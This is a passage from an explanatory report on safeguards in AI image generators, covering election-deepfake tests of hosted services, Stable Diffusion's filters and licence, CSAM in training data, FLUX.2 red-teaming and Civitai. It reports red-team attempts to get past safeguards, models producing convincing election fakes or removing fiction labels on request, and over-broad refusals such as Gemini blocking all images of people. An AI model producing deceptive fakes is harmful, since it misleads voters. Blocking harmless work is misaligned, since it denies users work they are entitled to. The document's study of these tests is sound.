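Google's central control made both the failure and the remedy unusually broad. Users had not chosen the setting and could not turn it off, but Google could stop the bad pictures everywhere in a single day. The remedy also went too far, since for six months no one could get even a drawing of a person walking a dog. If the maker of a downloadable model shipped a similar setting, users could remove it themselves, but the maker could not correct the copies of users who left it in place.

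### OpenAI's looser rules of March 2025

OpenAI moved towards refusing fewer requests when it launched GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025. Jang describes the change as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to more precise rules against real-world harm, and gives three main reasons for it: OpenAI's staff cannot foresee all the good uses of a new tool; possible abuses are easy to imagine, while small everyday benefits, such as a joke between friends, are easy to undervalue; and nobody sees the useful pictures that people would have made without a ban.

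The change was largest for public figures. OpenAI had tried to keep them out of DALL·E 3's pictures, but the new generator could depict them unless they opted out. Jang argued that OpenAI should not decide who is important enough for special protection. OpenAI also stopped automatically refusing to depict hate symbols, because they appear in educational and cultural material, and said it was working on better ways to detect harmful uses. It chose stronger protections for people under 18.

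Jang's general principle was that AI company employees should not be "arbiters" of what other people make. But OpenAI's employees still decided to allow depictions by default and require people who objected to opt out. A senator's press office can easily file an opt-out request, but a local candidate may not know the list exists until a fake picture is already circulating.

OpenAI's current rules are stricter about deception than depiction. The company says its usage policies prohibit deepfakes that contain political, sexual or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people. Its election rules forbid interfering in elections, discouraging people from voting and deceiving others about the origin of AI content. They also ban mass-produced campaign messages, including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the tools for tasks such as internal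 briefings and planning.

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced another change. ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-style illustration instead of a realistic picture when users request images that show election interference or that may discourage voting. The aim is to leave room for satire and commentary while making it harder to pass off an invented scene as evidence. The ban on election interference applies to cartoons too.

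### Election images in 2024

Independent tests can show whether a company enforces the rules it publishes. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four image tools, for a total of 160 runs. Half the prompts concerned Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and the rest concerned election fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers first used plain prompts and then tried to get around the safeguards. They counted a run as a failure if either attempt produced an image that at least two of three reviewers judged realistic and misleading.

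| Tool | Candidate prompts | Voting prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

The 30% and 24% in the candidate column are calculated from CCDH's other results. Midjourney did worst overall, although its rules already banned images intended to influence an election. OpenAI's policy at the time banned both politicians and ballot boxes as subjects. ChatGPT blocked every misleading picture of a candidate but failed on more than half of the voting prompts. This may be because software can recognize a famous name or face more easily than a false claim about an election. All of ChatGPT's failures came in the second round, when researchers were trying to get around its safeguards.

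A service can have a low failure rate without good moderation if its images are poor. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but many of its pictures contained errors that made them unconvincing, so a better image model with the same rules would have had a higher failure rate.

CCDH tested each tool once, whereas Greene and colleagues repeated their test every week for 18 weeks around the election. They collected 200 news headlines about eight politicians, turned each into a photographic prompt and had a language model write a second version of each prompt. Each week they sent the resulting 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, an art service running a modified version of Stable Diffusion, for a total of 7,200 requests to each company between 4 August and 30 November 2024.

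OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests and Stability AI 15%, while StarryAI blocked none. OpenAI and Stability AI had similar totals but very different policies. OpenAI generally blocked between 15% and 20% a week and removed names from most of the prompts it accepted. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64%, 85 times the previous week's rate. It blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. The stricter blocking ended two weeks after the election.

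Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's published policy to explain the jump. Users could not have learned the rules from experience either, because only three prompts across the services were blocked in every week of the study, and two companies rarely blocked the same prompt in the same week. The prompts came from real headlines, so they represent political news better than CCDH's list of likely hoaxes does. But some headlines came from unreliable sites and others described ordinary campaign events, so the blocking rate alone does not show how many decisions were right.

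### Public figures at a protest

By October 2025, several services had become more permissive. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology executives, at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok accepted all fifteen and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.

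Gemini had been among the most restrictive services in the Tow Center's tests. After Google released a new image generator that October, Gemini made realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Swift, Elon Musk and Andrew Cuomo. Results from a September test would therefore have been misleading a month later.

OpenAI let ChatGPT users depict public figures who had not opted out, but designed Sora, its video app, to show only people who had opted in. OpenAI told CJR that realistic video and audio raised greater concerns about likeness, misuse and deception.

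The fifteen requests show how far companies disagree about depicting real people. They do not measure harm in the way CCDH tried to, because a picture of a politician at a protest may be a harmless joke or part of a smear. Accepting a request does not guarantee a convincing result. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests to depict Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but the pictures did not look like him.

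### The 2026 midterms

In spring 2026, the Brennan Center tested six image generators with prompts based on familiar false claims about American elections, and all six produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. This result is not comparable with CCDH's 41% of runs, because a service fails the Brennan Center's test if it makes even one convincing fake.

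The results also varied between ChatGPT's slower and faster modes, although the same written policy covered both. The slower mode, which spends more time reasoning about a request, would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. Norden told Hendrix that the slower mode offered to attribute the memo to a "Department of Hypothetical Security" instead. The faster mode removed the label when asked.

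Some services also softened requests instead of refusing them. Runway, an image and video tool, replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a scene of ballot tampering. Ahmed argues that such substitutions are easy to reverse and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. According to Grok's response to the testers, its list of forbidden activities did not include election disinformation.

The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of the six companies, OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Its slower mode refused to make the Homeland Security memo, and its faster mode drew a cartoon of it.

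Two services had become easier to misuse, while the other three had changed little. Meta AI made a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though the invisible one remained. Meta, Google and OpenAI all had central control of their services, so central control does not explain why OpenAI added a protection while Google removed a mark that could have warned ordinary viewers.

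NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has reported less favourable results for both OpenAI and Google. It found that Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, illustrated all 30 false claims it was given at the first attempt. The claims had spread in October and November 2025, and one was about people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona. In late October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

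That result appeared within a week of Ahmed and Doyle's praise for OpenAI, but both can be correct. The Brennan Center's prompts concerned election fraud, which the new cartoon rule covers, while NewsGuard's concerned individual candidates. OpenAI's figure for political prompts, 0.35%, is also much lower than NewsGuard's, but OpenAI wrote the prompts itself and judged the results by its own policy, which can permit a picture of a public figure that supports a false story.

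These tests show that people could make such pictures with popular services. That is a reason for precaution, but it is weak evidence about how many votes the pictures might change, because none of the tests measures their effect on voters. According to CJR, deepfakes did not play a large part in the 2024 US election, despite widespread fears.

### Is it better for one company to decide?

The main argument for central rules is that a company can correct a problem for everyone without each user's cooperation. OpenAI's cartoon rule protects against users who would never install such a safeguard themselves. The company can also learn from attempted abuse. Greene and colleagues note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of candidates in the month before the 2024 election, a record that nobody could compile for models running on home computers.

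This argument depends on the company continuing to want the safeguard. Meta AI's fake executive order and Gemini's missing watermark show that protection can weaken between tests. Competition may encourage this weakening, because users notice a refused request immediately, while the harm from an accepted one usually falls on someone else.

Jang worries that broad rules prevent worthwhile pictures, and Ahmed worries that permissive ones allow fakes. OpenAI's cartoon rule is a compromise between these concerns. It lets a satirist use ChatGPT to draw a stolen election, but a film-maker can't get a realistic still for a drama about one. This restriction seems modest compared with refusing the whole subject, particularly if the film-maker can use other tools.

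Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend than the rules themselves. Companies have some reason to keep filter details private, since a full description would help people avoid the filters, but that doesn't justify making users discover a policy change through refused requests, as Stability AI's customers did in 2024. OpenAI announced its cartoon rule publicly, so users and researchers knew what to expect, and it did so without revealing how the filter detects a request.

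Outside researchers can only partly make up for missing information. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, generated 8,700 images to examine how three services depicted politicians. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* explains that such work is expensive, that many services offer no interface for automated tests, and that random variation requires large samples. By the time researchers have collected enough images, the company may have changed the model or its rules.

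## Stable Diffusion and FLUX: safeguards in models that anyone can download

When OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should draw election fraud only as a cartoon, it applied the rule to every user by changing its own servers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't fix mistakes in the copies people have already downloaded, so it has to choose its safeguards before release. The makers of Stable Diffusion ran into this problem in 2022, within months of its release, and some of them later took a more cautious approach with FLUX.

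### The release of August 2022

Stable Diffusion is based on latent diffusion, a method that Björn Ommer's CompVis research group developed at LMU Munich. The network removes noise from a compressed version of a picture, and a decoder then expands the result. This takes much less computing power than working on every pixel. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, two researchers from the group, led the work on Stable Diffusion with backing from the start-up Stability AI. The finished model needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, so it could run on a good gaming computer.

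Stability AI first planned to give the weights only to people who registered and explained why they wanted them. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, report that this achieved little because the weights leaked online a few days before the release on 22 August. After that, nobody needed approval to get them.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, a licence and a safety classifier. The classifier checked finished pictures and removed those that "may not be desired by the model user". That wording suggests it was meant to spare users pictures they didn't want, rather than to stop someone who wanted a harmful one. The software package included the classifier by default, but it was separate from the model's weights. Stability AI said that users could adjust it. Anyone running the model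 could also leave it out.

The classifier also raised so many false alarms that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other tools to identify inappropriate pictures. A filter that often blocks harmless pictures gives even well-meaning users a reason to disable it.

Stability AI also ran the model as a paid service, DreamStudio. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*, people could pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it for free and run it without any.

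### What the licence asks of users

The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lets people use, change and share the model for free, including for business. In return, they agree not to use it to break the law, exploit or harm minors, defame or harass people, or spread provably false information in order to harm someone. The licence does not ban nudity as such. It also forbids some uses that have little to do with pictures, such as giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

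These restrictions still apply when the model is shared or modified. A company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and builds a portrait app on the result must bind its customers to the same restrictions and give them a copy of the licence. Users are accountable for the pictures they make, and the developers offer the model "as is", with almost no liability.

The licence gives the developers grounds to act against a business that openly breaks the rules, and they can usually identify and contact a business. The licence is much weaker against someone who makes abusive pictures at home, because the developers would have to learn of the pictures and find the person. That person may already be committing a crime and is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of also breaching a licence.

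### Version 2.0 and its critics

In November 2022, Stability AI tried a safeguard that users could not simply leave out. A model trained on few nudes is bad at generating them. Stability AI had trained its models on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the non-profit group LAION. For version 2.0, it filtered adult content out of the training pictures, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

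Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, gave child protection as the reason for removing NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2's training data. A model that has learned about both children and sexual content can combine them, even if no single training picture did. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his conclusion: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW."

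Users also found that the model had become worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists such as the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. This had a different cause, a change in the text encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers that guide the denoising. Version 1 used an encoder from OpenAI, which had learned from many captions naming artists and celebrities, according to Mostaque. Version 2.0 used one that LAION had trained on its own data, where such names were rarer. Mostaque denied that the company had removed artists' work. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, still thought it reasonable to suspect that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. Getty Images sued Stability AI over its training pictures a few months later.

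Some users accused the company of censorship, as others had accused OpenAI and Midjourney. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that people who missed the old content could fine-tune the model to restore it. He compared the model to a pizza base to which users add their own toppings. In answering the charge of censorship, he also conceded that retraining the model would undo the filter.

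The filter also caused problems for everyone else. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further. The looser filter still excluded adult content but removed fewer harmless pictures.

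LAION (2024) later published figures for two cleaned versions of its dataset, made using software that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. For one version, LAION removed about 65 million pictures that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their captions. For the stricter version, it removed most pictures scoring above 0.45, bringing the total removed to about 176 million. That is only 3% of the dataset, but a model will be noticeably worse at drawing people if most of the removed pictures show them.

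Users did not have to switch to the new version, and more than a year later an older, lightly filtered one was still the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to a Stanford report quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Thiel, who wrote the report, attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the filtered versions. Stability AI's filter was therefore least effective against the people it was mainly meant to stop, because they had the strongest reason to keep the old version.

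### Why a release cannot be recalled

A downloaded weights file has no connection to the developer that made it. When the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected file, but the old one keeps working. The developer could also supply a program that checks for updates, but other people's programs can run the same weights without that check.

Under the Stable Diffusion licence, the licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developers had no technical means of restricting or updating a copy on somebody's disk. The licence also makes the permission to copy and share the model irrevocable, so people could still legally pass on version 1 after version 2.0 appeared, provided they kept to the conditions.

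Google could, within a day, stop Gemini from generating images of people. The developer of a downloadable model can ask hosting sites to take down copies, or it can release a new version good enough that people want to switch. Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows how a safeguard can discourage people from switching by making the pictures worse.

### Child abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, Thiel and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). This gave people a more serious reason to withdraw old models.

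The researchers searched for abuse images without viewing them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they mainly used hashing tools, which reduce a picture to a digital fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. They reported matches to the authorities' clearing house in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, of which the researchers validated 1,008.

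LAION withdrew the dataset at once and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It then compared its links with 16.2 million fingerprints, mostly from child protection groups in Canada and Britain. In August 2024, it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that had matched. LAION regards this number as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead by then. It also complained that the Stanford researchers had known of the links for weeks or months and could have let it act sooner, but that it heard of their report from a journalist one day before publication.

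LAION had also filtered its data before the original release. It concluded that the best automatic filters were not reliable enough alone, and advised anyone who collects pictures from the web to check them against child protection groups' lists. Those lists contain only known abuse images, so the check can miss new ones.

The 1,008 validated links are about one in every 5.8 million, so it is hard to say how much they affected what Stable Diffusion can draw. A model could probably produce such pictures without having seen any, as follows from Mostaque's reasoning. But the children in those images are real, and the images' small share of the data does not excuse using pictures of their abuse to build a product.

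Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for their withdrawal and told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. Version 1.5 nonetheless stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when Runway, which had published it there, took it down. Runway called this a planned retirement of old research models. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public.

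The removal had little visible effect. Hawkins and colleagues counted the model's 3 million monthly downloads in early 2025, months after Runway had withdrawn its copy, so those downloads must have come from copies that other people had uploaded.

### FLUX and testing before release

Rombach later co-founded Black Forest Labs and became its chief executive. By 2026, the company had about 90 staff in Germany and the United States. It sells access to its FLUX models and publishes the weights of some. In March 2025, it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, and gained access to the charity's detection tools (Internet Watch Foundation, *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content*, 2025).

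Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models. The company filters known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data. It then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress its ability to make NCII or CSAM, either from a written prompt or by altering an uploaded photograph. Uploaded photographs matter because recent models can edit pictures, so a user doesn't need a model trained on pictures of the victim.

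The company also tests its models repeatedly during development. Outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of an earlier family, FLUX.1 Kontext, according to the model card published by NVIDIA. Repeated testing shows whether a safeguard still works after the next round of training. For instance, developers often distil a finished model by training a smaller or faster one to imitate it, and the copy may not behave exactly like the original.

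Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to try to make the FLUX.2 models produce NCII and CSAM. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, including direct requests, disguised ones and attempts to alter uploaded pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the model card for the largest of the five, adds that some tests combined several uploaded pictures. Human reviewers judged the results. When checking for potential NCII, for example, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable.

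Cinder ran the same tests on other companies' open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its own models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. Its safety training had cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The small "klein" models did best, which is encouraging because people are most likely to run those at home.

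These are substantial improvements, but Black Forest Labs gives the rates only relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers cannot tell how often FLUX.2 failed. The reduction of 77% to 98% means that of every 100 attacks that succeeded on an early checkpoint, between 2 and 23 still worked on the released model. The company also commissioned the study and published the results itself.

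A low failure rate protects less when nobody limits the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each try, and the tries are independent, someone who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance (1 - 0.99^100) of getting at least one harmful picture. A hosted service might ban that person long before then. Black Forest Labs says that ordinary moderation by whoever runs the model could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities.

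### The hosted and the downloaded FLUX

Black Forest Labs handles moderation on its own service. Business customers who build on FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], which is available only through the company's API, cannot remove the filters for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The company also provides filters to people who download a model, but relies on the licence to make them use the filters.

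| Safeguard | On the company's service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Built into the model | Built into the model, but users can add training data |
| Training against NCII and CSAM | Built into the model | Built into the model, but fine-tuning may weaken it |
| Filters on prompts and pictures | The company runs them | Supplied separately; some licences require filtering |
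| Mark of AI origin | The company adds C2PA metadata | The company links to the standard; users decide |
| Reports to child protection authorities | The company reports to NCMEC | Nobody reports automatically |
| Response to abuse | The company can ban the user | The company can ask websites and businesses to stop |

Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require a business that runs FLUX on its own computers to either maintain filters or review its pictures for unlawful content before passing them on. A design studio whose art director checks every picture could therefore comply without an automatic filter.

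The licences differ between models. FLUX.2 [dev] and the larger klein models, which have 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), have a non-commercial licence. It treats fine-tuned versions as derivatives, so modifying a model does not free people from the terms. Black Forest Labs released the two smaller klein models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not list forbidden uses. Its model card for one of them, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, does list forbidden uses, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The list is therefore guidance, and people who ignore it do not break the licence, though they must still obey the law.

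This arrangement makes some sense if the small models are both weaker and safer, as the company's tests suggest. It also means the models best suited to home computers come with the fewest contractual duties.

Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. The smaller klein models needed about 13 GB of graphics memory, while Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) runs on cards with as little as 8 GB. The model, released in October under its own licence, can edit pictures using up to ten reference images. In the company's own evaluations, it ranks ahead of larger open models.

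For its newest model, Black Forest Labs has chosen a middle course between letting anyone download the weights and keeping them private. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, offers the model through an API and invites companies to license FLUX weights and fine-tune them with help from its engineers. Black Forest Labs cannot check every picture that a licensed model makes on a customer's computers, but it at least knows who has the weights.

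### How long trained-in limits last

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's tests did not directly measure what happens when people fine-tune FLUX.2 or add a LoRA. It expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. That is plausible, but the company has not shown how much more an attacker would need.

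How long a safeguard lasts probably depends on how the developer imposed it. A separate filter offers no protection once someone runs the model without it. Training that suppresses a behaviour goes further, but the network may still hold much of the underlying knowledge, which later training could bring back. Filtering the training data should last longest, since a user then has to supply what the model never learned. Mostaque made the same point as a developer, saying that it is hard to remove content from a trained model and much easier to add it.

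Fine-tuning is meant to add content to a model, and developers want their customers to do it. Black Forest Labs built the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein for fine-tuning and advertised support for LoRA training from the first day. A company that wants pictures of its own furniture uses the same general technique as a person who wants to restore forbidden content, so a developer can't easily hinder one without hindering the other. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, which draws on work by the child safety group Thorn, warns that abusers can fine-tune models whose makers had good intentions.

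Making a safeguard harder to remove still helps if it deters casual offenders, who may be numerous. Even a modest barrier would stop many people if everyone had to retrain the model themselves, but once one person uploads a retrained version, others only have to download it. The same is true of add-ons that depict real people. The durability of a safeguard in the weights therefore depends partly on whether hosting sites remove the models that undo it. Black Forest Labs counts on moderation by Hugging Face and Civitai to limit the spread of malicious versions.

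Older models also stay in circulation after safer ones are released. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test its rivals' models partly to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. If many unsafe models are available, publishing a safer one may add little harm. This argument weakens as quality improves, because more realistic images can do more damage. Every developer can also point to the others' earlier releases to justify its own.

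### What openness offers

Outside scrutiny is one of the better-supported benefits of open models. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that they let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". The developer cannot change a downloaded checkpoint during a study or ban researchers for testing it. Published weights also let Cinder run its tests on models from companies that had not hired it.

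People can learn little about a model's training data from its weights alone. LAION complains that most developers of open-weight models keep their data secret, which makes their results impossible to reproduce. The Stanford researchers could find the abuse images because LAION had published its list of links. If a company had trained a closed model on similar material, outsiders might never have found out.

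Privacy clearly benefits people who need to keep legitimate work confidential. A manufacturer can make pictures of an unreleased product without sending the design to another company, and a doctor can work with patients' photographs on a hospital computer. The same privacy also hides abuse, and a developer cannot limit it to legitimate users.

The argument that downloadable models save money is weaker than it was in 2022. Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 per picture for FLUX 3 Image Klein on its own service, so 1,000 pictures can cost about $9, far less than a graphics card. Running a model at home saves money mainly for people who make many pictures or already own the hardware. Stability AI's broader claim still holds. Very few people can afford to train a good image model from scratch, but many can adapt one, and they have used Stable Diffusion for purposes its makers did not plan.

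Downloadable models give artists control over both technique and subject. A painter who works with nudes cannot use Midjourney for them, however serious the work. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion argued that nobody restricts what artists paint, so new tools should be just as free. The comparison leaves out the skill and time needed to paint a real person convincingly, which have limited abuse even without rules.

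In a June 2026 speech, published as Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach called on governments and industry to make open and responsible development the norm. His company has a commercial interest in this, since its open models attract developers who may later pay for a licence or the hosted service.

### Who is responsible for foreseeable misuse?

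In late 2022, Casper and colleagues at MIT thought the harms outweighed such benefits. They held both Stability AI and OpenAI responsible, although OpenAI had tightly controlled its own model.

Casper and colleagues accept that OpenAI's precautions with DALL·E 2 worked well. The company filtered training data, prompts and generated images, made users register, banned those who kept trying to break the rules, and kept the weights secret. But in April 2022 it published a paper that showed such a model was possible and described much of the method. Less than five months later, Stable Diffusion gave anyone similar abilities without the precautions. OpenAI had seen others copy its earlier language model GPT-3, yet its risk report hardly mentioned copying. They conclude that a company should answer for all the foreseeable consequences of its systems, including what imitators do.

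They criticize Stability AI more directly for publishing the model with a filter that users could disable. People soon used the model and its fine-tuned versions for pornography, including intimate pictures of real people. They also blame Hugging Face for distributing the model. They are not convinced that image generators have any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment, and they weigh this against the devastation that fake sexual images can cause their victims.

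Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, disputed several steps in its argument. One objected that entertainment has real value, and that the same reasoning would have condemned film in the 1910s because it could carry propaganda. This reader also asked for an estimate of the number of victims, and argued that somebody else would have built such a model if OpenAI had held back. Another pointed out that people use cameras for sex crimes, yet society does not restrict them for that reason.

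Casper and colleagues replied that even if such generators were inevitable, a delay would have given law and safety research a chance to catch up. They cited a count of about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019, before the new tools existed, as a sign that the problem was not small. They also denied wanting a government ban and pointed to the powers of existing regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission.

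The case against OpenAI is the weaker half of the argument. DALL·E 2 inspired Stability AI, but Rombach and Esser built Stable Diffusion on their own group's earlier work on latent diffusion, so a similar model might well have appeared without OpenAI's paper. If publishing an idea made people responsible for every product later built on it, the Munich researchers would be as much to blame as OpenAI, and much ordinary science would be hard to defend.

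Stability AI had more direct control over what happened. It chose to support the release of the weights in August, knowing that users could adjust the filter. In November, its founder said that an open model should not combine children with sexual content. If the danger was obvious by then, it is hard to argue that the company could not have foreseen it three months earlier. The licence makes users accountable for their pictures, and they bear the main blame for abuse, but a contract between a developer and its users cannot settle what either owes to the victim.

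Some commenters wanted to regulate what people do with the technology instead of who may create it, for example by treating fake pornography like other sexual offences. Casper and colleagues also support stronger remedies for victims, including the law professor Danielle Citron's proposals to let victims sue without revealing their names and to let courts order platforms to remove or block intimate images. But they object that these remedies come after the pictures have spread, when a court can do nothing about copies it does not know of.

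## Civitai: a marketplace for modified models

Many people who adapt Stable Diffusion or FLUX share their versions on Civitai, a website that Justin Maier started in 2022. Maier had tried Midjourney that August but found it limited in speed and style, according to an interview republished by AIPressRoom. He joined the Stable Diffusion community instead and made a model of each member of his family. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

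Midjourney chooses how its default model renders images, while Civitai leaves that choice to the people who upload models. Civitai still decides which models to host, how users find them and which ones to run on its own servers.

### Uploads, combinations and bounties

A creator who uploads a checkpoint or LoRA gives it a page with a description, searchable tags and example pictures. Other users can download the file or generate pictures with it on the site. They pay for generation with Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per 1,000, and can also tip creators with it.

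Users often combine several files. An illustrator might choose a checkpoint that is good at animals, then add a LoRA for a watercolour style and another for a particular fox. If W stands for the checkpoint's weights, the program calculates:

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Each product BA is the change that one LoRA makes, and the user chooses its strength, s. At a strength of 0, a LoRA has no effect. If the watercolour look overwhelms the fox, the illustrator can lower s₁ and try again.

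People can also merge two checkpoints, for example by taking a weighted average of their weights, and upload the result as a new model. One creator whom Kang and colleagues interviewed described combining a model that was good at lighting with another that produced high-resolution pictures. Another creator said Civitai had no "authentic" models, because people had built all of them from earlier ones.

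When nobody has made the model a user wants, the user can post a bounty that describes the request, usually includes example pictures and offers a reward in Buzz. Other people submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more of them. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 30% for finished pictures, and requesters had made an award in 84% of cases.

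The rewards averaged only $5 to $6. Some requesters offered extra payments in the comments, so the true average is probably higher. Even so, most creators probably worked for enjoyment or recognition as much as for money.

### Why the results vary so much

Most of the creators in Kang and colleagues' study were hobbyists, and 17 of the 19 did other work full-time. Some trained their models on high-resolution pictures without watermarks, some took their own photographs, and one used AI-generated pictures when he could not find suitable ones. These choices affect every picture a model makes, but the person who downloads the model may know little about them.

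A specialized model can be very good at one subject. One creator found that Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, produced a kimono or something unrelated when asked for a hanbok, a traditional Korean costume. He collected pictures of hanbok, labelled each one by hand and used them to train a specialized model. Such a model may draw a better hanbok than a more powerful general model, but it may be no better at drawing other things, such as a bicycle.

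Training pictures can also add features users didn't ask for. Interviewees complained that the anime pictures people commonly use for fine-tuning exaggerate women's breasts and hips. A user who wants an ordinary female character may therefore get a sexualized one.

Combinations are even harder to predict. A LoRA trained on one checkpoint may work badly with another, and two LoRAs may change the same weights in conflicting ways. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 compatible LoRAs, not counting different strength settings, so no creator can test more than a few.

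### Examples, settings and ratings

Example pictures show users what a model can do, which helps them choose one. People often publish the prompt and settings too, so a user with the same files can come close to reproducing an example and then change one word at a time. Ghosh and colleagues mention a research dataset of 6 million prompts from Civitai, with the resulting images and related data.

Creators have reason to display their best work, perhaps five pictures out of 100, so a beginner should not expect the same quality at the first attempt. Downloads and likes are another clue to a model's quality, although a mediocre model of a popular character may get more of them than an excellent model of a hanbok.

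Civitai also labels pictures by content, from PG to XXX, and users can blur the more explicit ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared these labels with OpenAI's moderation tool, counting a bounty as mature if Civitai rated any of its pictures R or above. The two systems agreed on 77% of bounties, and Civitai was generally stricter. Agreement rose to 84% when R-rated pictures no longer counted as mature, which means that much of the disagreement concerned borderline material. The labels describe only the pictures on the page, so a LoRA with only PG examples may still produce explicit pictures.

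Models can also disappear from the site. GYIBB's *Civitai Review (2026)* (2026), an automated summary of online comments, includes complaints that people lose access to models when creators delete them. An illustrator who had bookmarked the fox LoRA without downloading it could lose it halfway through a book.

### Models of real people

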